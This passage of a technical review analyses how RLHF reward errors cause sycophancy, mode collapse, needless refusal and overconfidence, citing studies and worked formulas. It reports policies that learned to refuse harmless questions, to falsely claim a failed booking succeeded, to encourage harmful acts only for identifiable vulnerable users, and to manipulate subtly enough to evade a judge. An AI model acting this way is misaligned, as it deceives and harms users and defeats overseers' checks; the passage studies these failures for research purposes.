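A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary reward scores correcting a mistaken user 0.5 points above agreeing with them, while the thumbs-up reward scores agreement one point higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 80% and the thumbs-up reward 20%, correction leads by 0.2 points. If the weights are 60% for the primary reward and 40% for the thumbs-up reward, agreement leads by 0.1. With beta at 0.1 and a reference policy that agrees 30% of the time, the trained policy agrees about 5% of the time in the first case and about 54%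 in the second. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users suggested that people liked the new model. Such trials measure thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users reward flattery, a test based on their ratings will favour the flattering model for the same reason that training did. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results from users.

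These accounts are good evidence of what OpenAI changed but weaker evidence of which change mattered. The company called its explanation an early assessment and said each change may have contributed. It did not report results from training the model without the thumbs-up signal, which would have been the most direct test.

### Training on users' own feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied this kind of training in simulation about six months earlier, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and had other language models play the users and give feedback. They trained it with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which uses individual thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings rather than comparisons. They repeated the training for several rounds, each time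 collecting feedback on the latest policy.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, simulated users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, rewarded encouragement, and the policy learned to encourage them. On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with the user's position, however extreme. When users were undecided about a harmful action and rated later conversation more highly if they had gone through with it, the policy learned to leave out the risks. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this last set-up is unrealistic.

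In another task, the policy tried to book a ticket for the user, but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when told about it. The policy learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. These users didn't prefer false answers, and would presumably have objected had they known. As with the robotic hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the feedback was systematically wrong because the evaluators couldn't see what had happened.

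Williams and colleagues then had 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement and the rest reward good advice. The policy learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. The covariance formula allows this because it applies to each prompt separately. If the conversation reveals which kind of user is speaking, agreement can rise towards 100% for one group while falling towards zero for the other, so good feedback from the 98% doesn't cancel the bias.

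A problem this rare is also hard to detect. If a policy gives harmful advice to 2% of users, a test that averages over all users will show almost no change. The manipulative policies often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the manipulation only slightly but improved scores on safety tests, which could give developers false confidence. Removing conversations that a language-model judge flagged as harmful worked better in some settings, but in others the policy learned subtler manipulation that the judge did not detect.

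The simulated users probably made targeting easier than it would be in practice. Williams and colleagues instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write backgrounds implying that the vulnerable users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Real users reveal such traits less clearly, and nobody knows how many of them would reward harmful encouragement. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to target a small group of users who give biased feedback, if it can distinguish them from the rest.

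## Mode collapse: how small reward differences remove variety

Mode collapse can leave every answer as good as before, unlike sycophancy and padding, which make individual answers worse. It becomes visible only when people ask for the same thing many times. Someone who gets one joke about coffee can't tell that everyone else got the same joke. Even a small error in the reward can cause mode collapse, because strong optimization turns a tiny gap between two scores into a near-certain choice of the higher-scoring answer.

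### How training breaks a tie

In the formula for the optimal policy, two responses to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when we take their ratio:

π*(A) / π*(B) = π_ref(A) / π_ref(B) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

Suppose A and B are equally good opening lines for a story and the reference policy uses them equally often, but the reward model happens to score A 0.5 higher. The trained policy then uses A exp(0.5/beta) times as often as B, which is 1.6 times as often with beta at 1 and 148 times with beta at 0.1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) considers a score difference of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, a value it describes as commonly used. The ratio then exceeds 10^43.

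Chance can easily produce an error of 0.5. If annotators have no preference between A and B, each label is a coin toss, and the lead estimated from n labels typically differs from its true value of zero by about 2/√n. That is 0.5 with 16 comparisons and 0.05 with 1,600. At 0.05, the policy uses the higher-scoring response only 1.6 times as often as the other, even with beta at 0.1. In practice, annotators rarely compare the same two responses more than a few times, so the reward model must extrapolate. The ten reward models that Banerjee and Gopalan trained on identical labels typically differed by about two points on a single response.

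The effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose the reference policy assigns equal probability to twenty equally good openings, and the reward errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. For a typical set of errors, the share of the opening with the largest positive error rises from 5% to about 11% with beta at 1, and to about 88% with beta at 0.1. A reward model trained on different comparisons would probably have favoured a different opening, but a single reward model favours the same one each time the prompt comes up.

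Random labelling errors don't cause this, since they leave an evenly split pair at 50%. If one response really is better, they help preserve variety by shrinking its learned lead. For example, if A's true lead is 0.5 and 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the learned lead shrinks to about 0.2. With beta at 0.1, the ratio then falls from 148 to about 7. In this simple case, having too few comparisons removes variety by chance, and labelling errors partly offset the loss.

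### Collapse with a perfect reward

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself causes mode collapse, even with unlimited computing power, good data and perfect optimization. The exponential applies to real differences in quality as well as to errors. If response A deserves a slightly higher score than response B, a weak KL penalty makes B vanish, even if most readers would be happy with either.

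Giving good responses equal rewards doesn't restore variety, because the exponential is then 1 and the responses keep the ratio they had under the reference policy. If the reference policy gives one correct answer 15 times as often as another, so does the optimal policy, whatever beta is.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, beta determines which one the optimal policy favours. In one of GX-Chen and colleagues' examples, the first response has a reward of 0.75 and the second has a reward of 1, but the first is about 6.7 times as likely under the reference policy. The optimal policy gives them equally often only when beta is about 0.13. A smaller beta favours the response with the higher reward, and a larger beta favours the one that is more likely under the reference policy.

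They tested the case of equal rewards by training Qwen2.5-3B to output 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the original model already favoured.

The formula predicts that the ratio between 1 and 2 should stay the same, so the training process must have widened it. The policy-gradient equation from Shang and colleagues suggests how. Suppose the model answers "1" 40% of the time, "2" 20% of the time, and gets the format wrong 40% of the time. The average reward is 0.6, so both numbers have an advantage of 0.4. But the logit for "1" grows at a rate of 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.16 and the logit for "2" at only 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.08. The ratio of 1 to 2 therefore keeps growing until the formatting errors disappear. After that, every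 mixture of 1 and 2 earns the same reward. Chance variation in the samples can then move the ratio in either direction, and only a weak KL penalty pulls it back.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximizing average reward, and argues that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, but only in the sense that every response the reference policy could give keeps a probability above zero. A response with a probability of 10^−43 meets this condition but will practically never be sampled.

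### When the majority takes everything

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, studied how RLHF can suppress minority preferences when people disagree. They call the extreme case, in which the trained model virtually ignores those preferences, preference collapse. In their example, 51% of annotators prefer one response and 49% prefer another. An accurate reward model scores the first response only 0.04 higher, but a policy trained without a KL penalty would always choose the first response.

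With a KL penalty, the result depends on beta. If the reference policy gives both responses equally often, the trained policy gives the majority's choice 60% of the time when beta is 0.1 and 98% of the time when beta is 0.01. With beta at 0.1, a preference of 70% to 30% becomes a split of 99.98% to 0.02%.

Xiao and colleagues stress that this happens even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. The reference policy can also add bias. With beta at 1, a 70% preference produces a 70% share if the reference policy gives the two responses equal probability. If it gives the majority's choice 80% and the other response 20%, the share becomes about 90%.

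Their solution replaces the KL penalty with a term that rewards randomness, so that the optimal policy reproduces the shares implied by the reward model. This reduced the KL divergence between the policy and those shares from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. This measure compares the policy with the reward model, so it doesn't show how well either matches what people want.

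It is also not always desirable for an assistant to give each answer in proportion to how many people prefer it. If 70% of people prefer coffee, an assistant asked to suggest a drink could reasonably suggest tea some of the time. But if 70% of annotators know that Cyril Ramaphosa is South Africa's president, the assistant shouldn't name Jacob Zuma in the other 30% of conversations.

### A preference for familiar text

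Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame the annotators' taste. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under a base model, meaning a model that has had no fine-tuning, and they write the reward as

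r = true reward + α · log π_ref

where α is the strength of the bias. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π* ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) · exp(true reward / β)

An exponent above 1 makes common responses more common. Suppose the reference policy tells one of two equally funny jokes 60% of the time and the other 40%. With α at 0.57 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, and the first joke's share rises to 94%.

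The value of 0.57 comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated the correctness and helpfulness of each response separately. *Verbalized Sampling* compares 6,874 pairs of responses that answer the same prompt and have the same correctness rating. The more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When two responses differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the odds that annotators found the more typical one more helpful were between 1.42:1 and 1.47:1.

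This is good evidence that annotators favour typical text, but weaker evidence about how much variety is lost as a result, because the estimate uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two jokes of 20 tokens each, the corresponding exponent is only about 1.3, which raises the first joke's share from 60% to about 63%. Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful, so part of α may reflect a reasonable preference.

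If typicality bias is real, collecting more labels won't remove it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve it, and that the effect persists as the preference data grow.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that requires no training: asking the model for five responses and the probability of each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one response at a time, so the trained models could still produce much of the missing variety. But this doesn't show that typicality bias removed it, since asking for several different responses could increase variety no matter what caused the collapse.

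Most of the benefit for jokes seems to come from asking for a list. On a four-point scale, people rated the diversity of jokes at 1.83 when the model wrote one at a time, 2.93 when it wrote a list, and 3.01 when it added probabilities to the list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) likewise found that verbalized sampling had little advantage over asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers to simple questions, it reached 92.8% coverage with that request and 77.6% with the original prompt from *Verbalized Sampling*.

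### Where models lose variety

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports an early measurement by Kirk and colleagues (2023), who found that models trained with RLHF gave less diverse responses than models that had only imitated demonstrations. That comparison doesn't show how much variety the imitation stage had already removed.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through each stage of training. They generated 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured semantic diversity, the average distance between responses after another model converts their meanings into lists of numbers. The "Think" models learned to reason before answering, while the "Instruct" models answered directly. The table gives each stage's effect as a percentage of the base model's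 diversity.

| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example responses | −62 | −38 |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning with checked answers | +4 | −5 |
| Diversity remaining | 38 | 34 |

The Think and Instruct models both lost most of their diversity while imitating examples, before any training on preferences or rewards, so reward errors can't explain most of the loss. The Think models imitated only two teacher models, which probably reduced their diversity. The Instruct models started from the Think models' first stage and then imitated a broader set of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. This fits the finding in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that imitating examples can either reduce or increase diversity, depending on the model and the data.

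DPO removed much more diversity from the Instruct models than from the Think models, perhaps because the Think models had little left. Karouzos and colleagues also tested models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty. These kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, so maximizing a reward doesn't always cause collapse within a normal training run. But they solved only 50% to 61% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 93% for Think and 80% for Instruct.

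None of these stages is classic RLHF, because the reinforcement learning used automatic checks, and language models judged some of the comparisons for DPO. GX-Chen and colleagues came closer to it when they trained Qwen3-1.7B on creative requests with a learned reward model. Semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.193 with two standard training methods. The number of clearly distinct responses fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and 3.88 with the other, which could easily be chance. The model had already been trained as a chat assistant, so it may have lost much of its variety before this experiment.

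In the same experiment, the variety of wording rose from 0.413 to about 0.5. Karouzos and colleagues saw a more extreme version in story writing: the Think models' score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Researchers who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

None of these experiments varied reward noise alone and measured diversity, so the claim that noise causes mode collapse rests on the formula. A direct test would be to train reward models on different numbers of comparisons and with different shares of flipped labels, keep beta and the starting policy fixed, and measure the variety among equally good responses. The derivation predicts that fewer comparisons would reduce this variety and that flipped labels would make the policy keep producing slightly worse responses for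 longer.

### Which losses matter

Some of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much by measuring diversity again among correct responses only. On HumanEval, a programming test, less than 10% of the loss remained, so most of it came from eliminating wrong programs. On MBPP, another programming test, 38% of the loss remained, and on mathematics 57% to 64% did. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, 83% remained.

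Even a real narrowing among correct answers may do little harm. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to about 80%. The same procedure raised the Think model's accuracy by only 0.4 points, because its answers were nearly identical. But the Think model was already right 93% of the time with a single answer, more often than the base model was with 16.

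Losing variety matters more on hard problems where one success in many attempts is enough, as when a program can check each attempt. If the first attempt fails, near-copies of it will probably fail too. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with checked answers often lowers the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, even as it raises the accuracy of a single attempt.

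In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories per prompt had as much variety as about 6.9 completely different stories, compared with about 2.6 for the trained models. Yet a language-model judge preferred the trained models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons. Someone who wants one story is better off with a trained model, but a thousand people who send it the same prompt will get stories that are much more alike than the base model's.

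Losing variety may matter most on contested questions. On prompts from PRISM, many of which are about values, the Think model's semantic diversity was 78% lower than the base model's. A separate classifier still found more contradiction than agreement among the Think model's responses, so they may still have expressed different positions in similar language. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions reflected a real range of views or an inconsistent model, and their measures don't show which views disappeared.

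## Hedging, needless refusal and overconfidence

A policy that has lost its variety may have converged on refusals or caveats. The usual explanation is that the reward penalizes confident mistakes more than hedges, so hedging earns the most on average when it is uncertain which answer will be rewarded. This reasoning holds only for rewards that do penalize confident mistakes more. In several experiments, reward models instead gave lower scores to expressions of doubt, and training made the policies overconfident.

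### When hedging pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −2 and a hedge earns 0.2. If the policy's answer has a probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2

This is more than 0.2 only when p is above about 73%. A policy that is 60% sure loses 0.2 points on average by answering and gains 0.2 by hedging. For other rewards, hedging pays whenever p is below

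(reward for a hedge − reward for a wrong answer) / (reward for a right answer − reward for a wrong answer)

The incentive to hedge arises because a wrong answer scores further below a hedge than a correct answer scores above it, not because of random noise. Errors that average zero for each kind of response leave the threshold unchanged. Randomly flipped labels can move it slightly, because they shrink large score gaps more than small ones. If a reward model learned these three scores from equal numbers of comparisons between each pair, flipping 30% of the labels would lower the threshold from 73% to about 71%, so the policy would hedge slightly less.

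That asymmetry can be appropriate. A wrong drug dose is much worse than advice to ask a pharmacist, so designers may want the policy to hedge unless it is quite sure. The reward is wrong only if it penalizes wrong answers too heavily or rewards hedges too much. If a wrong answer should score −1, the threshold for answering should be 60%, and the policy hedges needlessly when its chance of being right is between 60% and 73%.

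The calculation doesn't explain why a model would hedge on a question as easy as seven times eight. A policy that is 99% sure earns 0.97 on average by answering. It would hedge only if hedging earned more reward than even a right answer, or if it couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones. If it couldn't tell them apart and was right 70% of the time overall, it would earn 0.1 per question by always answering and 0.2 by always hedging, so it would hedge on everything.

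Other rewards encourage guessing. If a right answer earns 1 and both wrong answers and hedges earn 0, a wild guess never earns less than a hedge. Automatic checks in mathematics often score answers this way.

### Refusals and apologies as reward hacks

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, count excessive caution as a form of reward hacking. They had GPT-4 flag a response as hacked if it repeated itself severely, strayed far from the question, or refused a harmless question out of exaggerated concern for safety. This defines needless refusal as reward hacking without testing whether the reward caused it, so a refusal would count even if the policy had learned it before RLHF.

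Their examples give more evidence about the cause. Before RLHF, the model responded to a question about keeping a chinchilla as a pet by describing the animal. After training against a standard reward model, it refused on ethical grounds and repeatedly urged the user to seek support. It gave similar replies to questions about the value of imported cars and about putting out food for wild deer. A policy trained against the same reward model with a KL penalty answered all three questions.

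The difference suggests that the reward model scored refusals too highly and strong optimization exploited the error. Uncertainty is an unlikely explanation, since a question about chinchillas is plainly harmless. But Miao and colleagues chose these examples for illustration, so we can't tell from them how common such refusals were.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which the reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses that contained an apology. The policy learned to include apologies and kept doing so until training collapsed. This is a single case study without a comparison run, so it doesn't show how often reward models learn to overrate apologies.

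Needless refusals were a familiar problem in early chat models. Llama 2 Chat, which Meta released in 2023, wouldn't explain how to kill a Linux process. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on RLHF lists hedging and excessive apology among the habits of over-optimized models from that period. Lambert blames the refusals mainly on developers' caution when safety was one of the few things they could reliably steer with RLHF. If annotators followed instructions to prefer refusals, the reward model may have learned what its developers asked for. Lambert adds that the complaint faded quickly, which would be surprising if RLHF inevitably caused needless refusal.

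### Training with a reward that favours refusal

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to testing the hedging calculation. They trained Qwen3-VL models, which take images and text, to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones. Fixed rules set the rewards, without human feedback. The "outcome-only" reward depended mainly on the type of request and whether the model refused. The "answer-aware" reward gave half the points shown in the table, plus up to 3 points for sharing words with a reference response.

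| Request | Outcome-only, refuse | Outcome-only, answer | Answer-aware, refuse | Answer-aware, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3 | −3 | +2 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1 |
| Ambiguous | +2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Suppose the policy assigns probability q to a request being risky and 1 − q to it being harmless. Under the outcome-only reward, the expected reward is 4.5q − 1.5 for refusing and 1.5 − 4.5q for answering, so refusing has the higher expected reward once q exceeds one third. With a penalty of 0.01 points per word, that threshold falls to one sixth if an answer is 150 words longer than a refusal. For ambiguous requests, the outcome-only reward favours refusal outright.

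A larger Qwen model judged whether each response was a reward hack. With only clearly risky or harmless requests, it flagged 42.6% of responses from the 2-billion-parameter model trained on the outcome-only reward, and 18.3% from the 32-billion-parameter model. With the answer-aware reward, the figures were 25.5% and 11.9%. The judge also scored the 32-billion-parameter model's responses before and after training, and 54.9% got worse with the outcome-only reward.

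These results show that training on a badly designed reward can make responses worse, but they don't isolate the effect of the asymmetry. The answer-aware reward still favours refusal once q exceeds about 36%, if we ignore the points for matching words. Those points, or the smaller weight on refusing and answering, are therefore a more likely reason for the improvement. The judge also counted generic and irrelevant answers as hacks, so its figures are not refusal rates.

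Adding ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate of the 2-billion-parameter model by 5.5 points under the outcome-only reward and by 5.1 points under the answer-aware one. If the extra reward for refusing ambiguous requests were the main cause, the increase should have been much smaller under the answer-aware reward, which favours answering them. The 4-billion-parameter model's increases of 6.1 and 3.3 points fit that explanation better.

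In a more extreme test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact sentence of apology and refusal, whatever the request. Most other responses lost a point, although those containing "sorry" or "cannot" gained one. After training, the judge flagged between 45.5% and about 68% of responses, depending on the training algorithm and model size. A policy can therefore learn to exploit a reward for apologizing, as in the case Huang and colleagues describe. But Yao and colleagues added this reward deliberately, so their test can't show how often ordinary reward models contain one.

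### Reward models that penalize doubt

The hedging calculation assumes that the reward model can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it can't, a confident wrong answer scores as well as a confident right one, so confidence carries no risk. The reward model can still detect a doubtful tone, so whether the policy hedges depends on whether that tone scores higher or lower than a confident one.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested this with OpenAssistant's DeBERTa reward model by pairing questions about capital cities with phrases that express different degrees of certainty. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident phrases such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and doubtful ones such as "I think it's" scored −1.86. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the plain version would beat the doubtful one in more than 99% of comparisons. But the responses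 were only the openings of answers, so some of the difference in scores may reflect how the model scores fragments.

The preferences in the training data were much weaker. Across four datasets used to train that reward model, Zhou and colleagues found expressions of doubt in 4.47% of preferred responses and 5.02% of rejected ones. Confident phrases were also slightly more common in rejected responses, so annotators disliked doubt but did not favour explicit certainty. Some of their dislike of doubt may be a reasonable judgement of quality, since people who hedge often know less.

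Even a preference this slight can matter after optimization. If no pair contained doubt in both responses, these figures mean that responses expressing doubt won about 47% of their comparisons with responses that didn't, which corresponds to a reward deficit of 0.12. With beta at 0.1, a policy that initially used doubtful and direct wording equally often would end up using doubtful wording only 24% of the time.

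In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared identical RewardBench responses with different confidence scores attached, chosen at random from a high range (7 to 10) or a low range (0 to 3). Both models they tested, a standard reward model and a DPO-trained model used as one, consistently favoured the version with the higher score, whether the response was the better or the worse one in its original pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one had a high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than before.

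Annotators' choices can't directly explain this result, because preference data rarely contain numerical confidence scores. The models probably extrapolated from something else, such as a general preference for assured language, which would be a generalization error. Fein and colleagues found a similar penalty for doubt in 2026, so the problem isn't limited to older reward models.

### How training affects calibration

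Calibration also matters for the confidence a policy states in its answers. Researchers usually measure it by grouping answers with similar stated confidence, comparing each group's average confidence with its accuracy, and averaging the gaps. If a model gives 100 answers with 90% stated confidence and 60 are right, the gap for that group is 30 points.

Leng and colleagues found that PPO generally made models more accurate but widened the gap between their stated confidence and their accuracy. Stated confidence also became a poorer guide to which answers were right, which a uniform rise in scores would not explain. On commonsense questions, models trained with PPO or DPO gave mostly high confidence scores, while earlier versions trained only to imitate examples used more of the scale.

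An experiment by Leng and colleagues also suggests that the reward caused the overconfidence. They retrained the reward model to prefer high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. On school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B trained using PPO with the corrected reward model had a calibration gap 6.44 points smaller and accuracy 2.73 points higher than with ordinary PPO. Asking for confidence scores during training without correcting the reward model gave worse calibration than the full method, so exposure to the confidence scale doesn't explain all of the improvement.

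Zhou and colleagues found a similar change in wording in the GPT-3 family. The base model and the version trained to imitate examples both expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the RLHF version expressed certainty more often. They also asked nine deployed models to state their certainty when answering multiple-choice questions. Across these models, 47% of the confident answers were wrong, compared with 68% of the doubtful ones, so stated confidence was still somewhat informative.

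The reward model may not be the only cause of overconfidence. Yao and colleagues cite work by Bereket and Leskovec (2025) in which GRPO made models overconfident about outcomes that depend partly on chance.

Removing caveats also affects how people use the answers. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, participants decided whether to rely on an AI system's answers to hard trivia questions. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on explicitly confident ones. When an answer was phrased as uncertain, they looked it up about 90% of the time. A wrong answer stated plainly can therefore mislead people about as much as one stated with explicit confidence.

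Zhou and colleagues then had the system express confidence in five wrong answers during the first 20 questions. Participants made the right choice on only 86% of the later questions, even though the system's wording was reliable by then. When the system had instead expressed doubt about five right answers, their accuracy on the later questions recovered to 98%. Each condition had only about 20 to 25 participants, but the result gives developers a reason to treat confident mistakes as worse than unnecessary hedges.

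### How the same method produces both

RLHF can make a model too cautious on some prompts and overconfident on others because the reward for caution depends on the prompt. Suppose refusing a dangerous request scores 2 points more than complying, while hedging on a factual question scores 1 point less than answering directly. If the reference policy refuses 30% of dangerous requests and hedges on 30% of factual questions, a policy trained with a KL coefficient (beta) of 0.5 refuses 96% of dangerous requests and hedges on about 5% of factual questions.

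A policy trained with RLHF may refuse harmless requests for two reasons. The reward model may misclassify a harmless request as dangerous, perhaps because of a word such as "kill", or learn to reward the language of refusal regardless of the request. The rewards may also be correct for every request, but the policy can't always distinguish harmless requests from dangerous ones. It then refuses borderline requests because answering a dangerous one would lose more reward than refusing a harmless one. The rewards for clear requests in the study by Yao and colleagues create this incentive. More comparisons involving harmless requests that look dangerous could correct the reward model, but the second problem requires a policy that estimates risk more accurately or a different balance of rewards.

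Refusing and expressing doubt are also different behaviours. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" apologizes but expresses no uncertainty. A reward model could overrate that refusal and still penalize "I'm not sure, but I think it's Nouakchott", so evidence about refusals is weak evidence about hedging on facts.

It is plausible that reward errors cause needless refusal, but the evidence is incomplete. Researchers have produced the behaviour with rewards they designed, while the evidence from learned reward models consists mostly of individual examples. The evidence that reward errors cause hedging on factual questions is weaker, because the reward models in these studies usually penalized expressions of doubt. Ouyang and colleagues saw long hedging answers in InstructGPT, but these could have come from the labelling instructions or the demonstrations as easily as from a mistake in the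 reward model. The evidence is strongest for overconfidence, because correcting the reward model reduced it.

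## What happens to the failures when the reward is repaired

Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model so that it no longer favoured high confidence scores regardless of response quality, and the policy trained against it was less overconfident. Repairs like this can test whether a reward error causes a failure, because if it does, reducing the error should make the failure rarer or milder in the trained policy. Many studies show only that the reward model became more accurate, which is weaker evidence, since accuracy predicts the policy's behaviour poorly. A repair that changes several things at once can improve the policy without showing what caused the failure.

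### Correcting for flipped labels

One early repair makes the reward model less certain of its labels. With label smoothing, which Wang and colleagues tried in 2024, the model learns to give the chosen response a 90% chance of winning, for example, instead of 100%, so a wrong label has less influence. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct the loss instead. If chance flips a known fraction e of the labels, they minimize

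((1 − e) · loss on the recorded label − e · loss on the reversed label) / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the loss on the correct labels. But developers have to know e, and the formula uses the same e for every pair, although annotators make more mistakes on some comparisons than on others.

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate error rates for each example, using a small set of labels known to be clean. It works with single responses labelled good (1) or bad (0). For each response, μ is the chance that a good response was labelled bad, and ν is the chance that a bad one was labelled good. A small network guesses both rates, and the guesses convert the recorded label r into an estimate of the true one:

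(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ at 0.2 and ν at 0.1, a recorded 1 becomes 1.29 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.14. The corrected values average exactly 1 for good responses and 0 for bad ones.

The network adjusts its guesses until the estimated labels resemble the clean ones. It compares the two sets using optimal transport, which matches noisy examples to clean ones so that the total difference between them is as small as possible. This difference depends on both the labels and the responses' internal representations, so the network compares each response mainly with clean examples of similar content. The reward model then trains on a corrected loss like the one above, but with rates estimated for each example.

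Pan and colleagues tested this on three datasets. They kept 5% of the training labels clean and flipped some of the rest, with a probability that depended on the response. The table shows how much of the variation in the test ratings each reward model explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and a negative score means the model did worse than always predicting the average rating.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Corrected loss, one error rate for all | Corrected loss, separate error rates |
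|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.100 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.689 | 0.803 |

Estimating the error rates separately accounted for more than half of the improvement on UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, and slightly less than half on HelpSteer. A single error rate therefore only partly corrects uneven noise. "Clean" here means each dataset's original ratings, so the method would preserve any bias in them.

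The trained policies improved too. Pan and colleagues used GRPO to train two language models against the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models, then gave them prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. On the HarmBench test, Qwen3-8B gave safe responses 66.5% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 79.4% with CleanRM. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 52.2% and 69.6%.

This is good evidence that label errors weaken what a policy learns, but it doesn't show that they cause reward hacking. Training lasted only 20 updates, which Pan and colleagues found was enough for alignment without triggering overoptimization. The judge also counted every refusal of a harmful request as safe, and the safety tests didn't measure helpfulness on harmless requests, so a policy that refused everything would have earned a perfect score.

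### Limiting what the reward model can use

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) changes the reward model's last layer instead of its labels. A standard reward model multiplies each number in its internal representation by a positive or negative weight and adds up the results. The paper's model, BNRM, first converts the representation into 1,024 factors. Neither the factors nor their weights can be negative, and training pushes most of them towards zero. To represent uncertainty, the model draws both from probability distributions during training. This design is meant to put superficial features such as length into separate factors with weights near zero.

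BNRM was more accurate than a standard reward model, but little of its advantage came from resisting noise. In one experiment with 40,000 comparisons, BNRM ranked 74.2% of held-out pairs correctly and the standard model 68.8%. After Duan and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, BNRM ranked 71.8% correctly and the standard model 66.0%. The flips lowered BNRM's accuracy by 2.4 points and the standard model's by 2.8, so BNRM had nearly all of its advantage without them. Duan and colleagues also trained BNRM with five times the standard model's learning rate, which may explain part of the advantage.

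BNRM seemed to reduce length bias as well. On test pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.488 to 0.123. But accuracy on those pairs rose only from 33.6% to 36.3%, so the reward model still chose the worse response in nearly two thirds of them.

The results for trained policies are less clear. Duan and colleagues report that PPO with BNRM raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 12.15 points for one language model and 6.57 for another, but the individual scores imply gains of only about 7.5 and 0.2 points. About two thirds of the 7.5-point gain came from a trivia test, on which accuracy rose from 32.64% to 71.99%. PPO is unlikely to have taught the model that many facts, so it more plausibly changed how the model presented its answers.

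When GPT-4.1 compared answers from one trained policy with those of the original model, it preferred the trained policy 50% of the time, the original 22%, and neither 28%. This shows that training helped, but isolating BNRM's effect would require comparing that policy with one trained against a standard reward model. The best-of-N experiment did compare BNRM with a standard reward model. As N rose to 405, the standard model showed overoptimization, while BNRM's choices kept a higher gold reward. However, the gold model was trained on the same collection of preference data, so it may share biases with both. None of the policy experiments added label noise.

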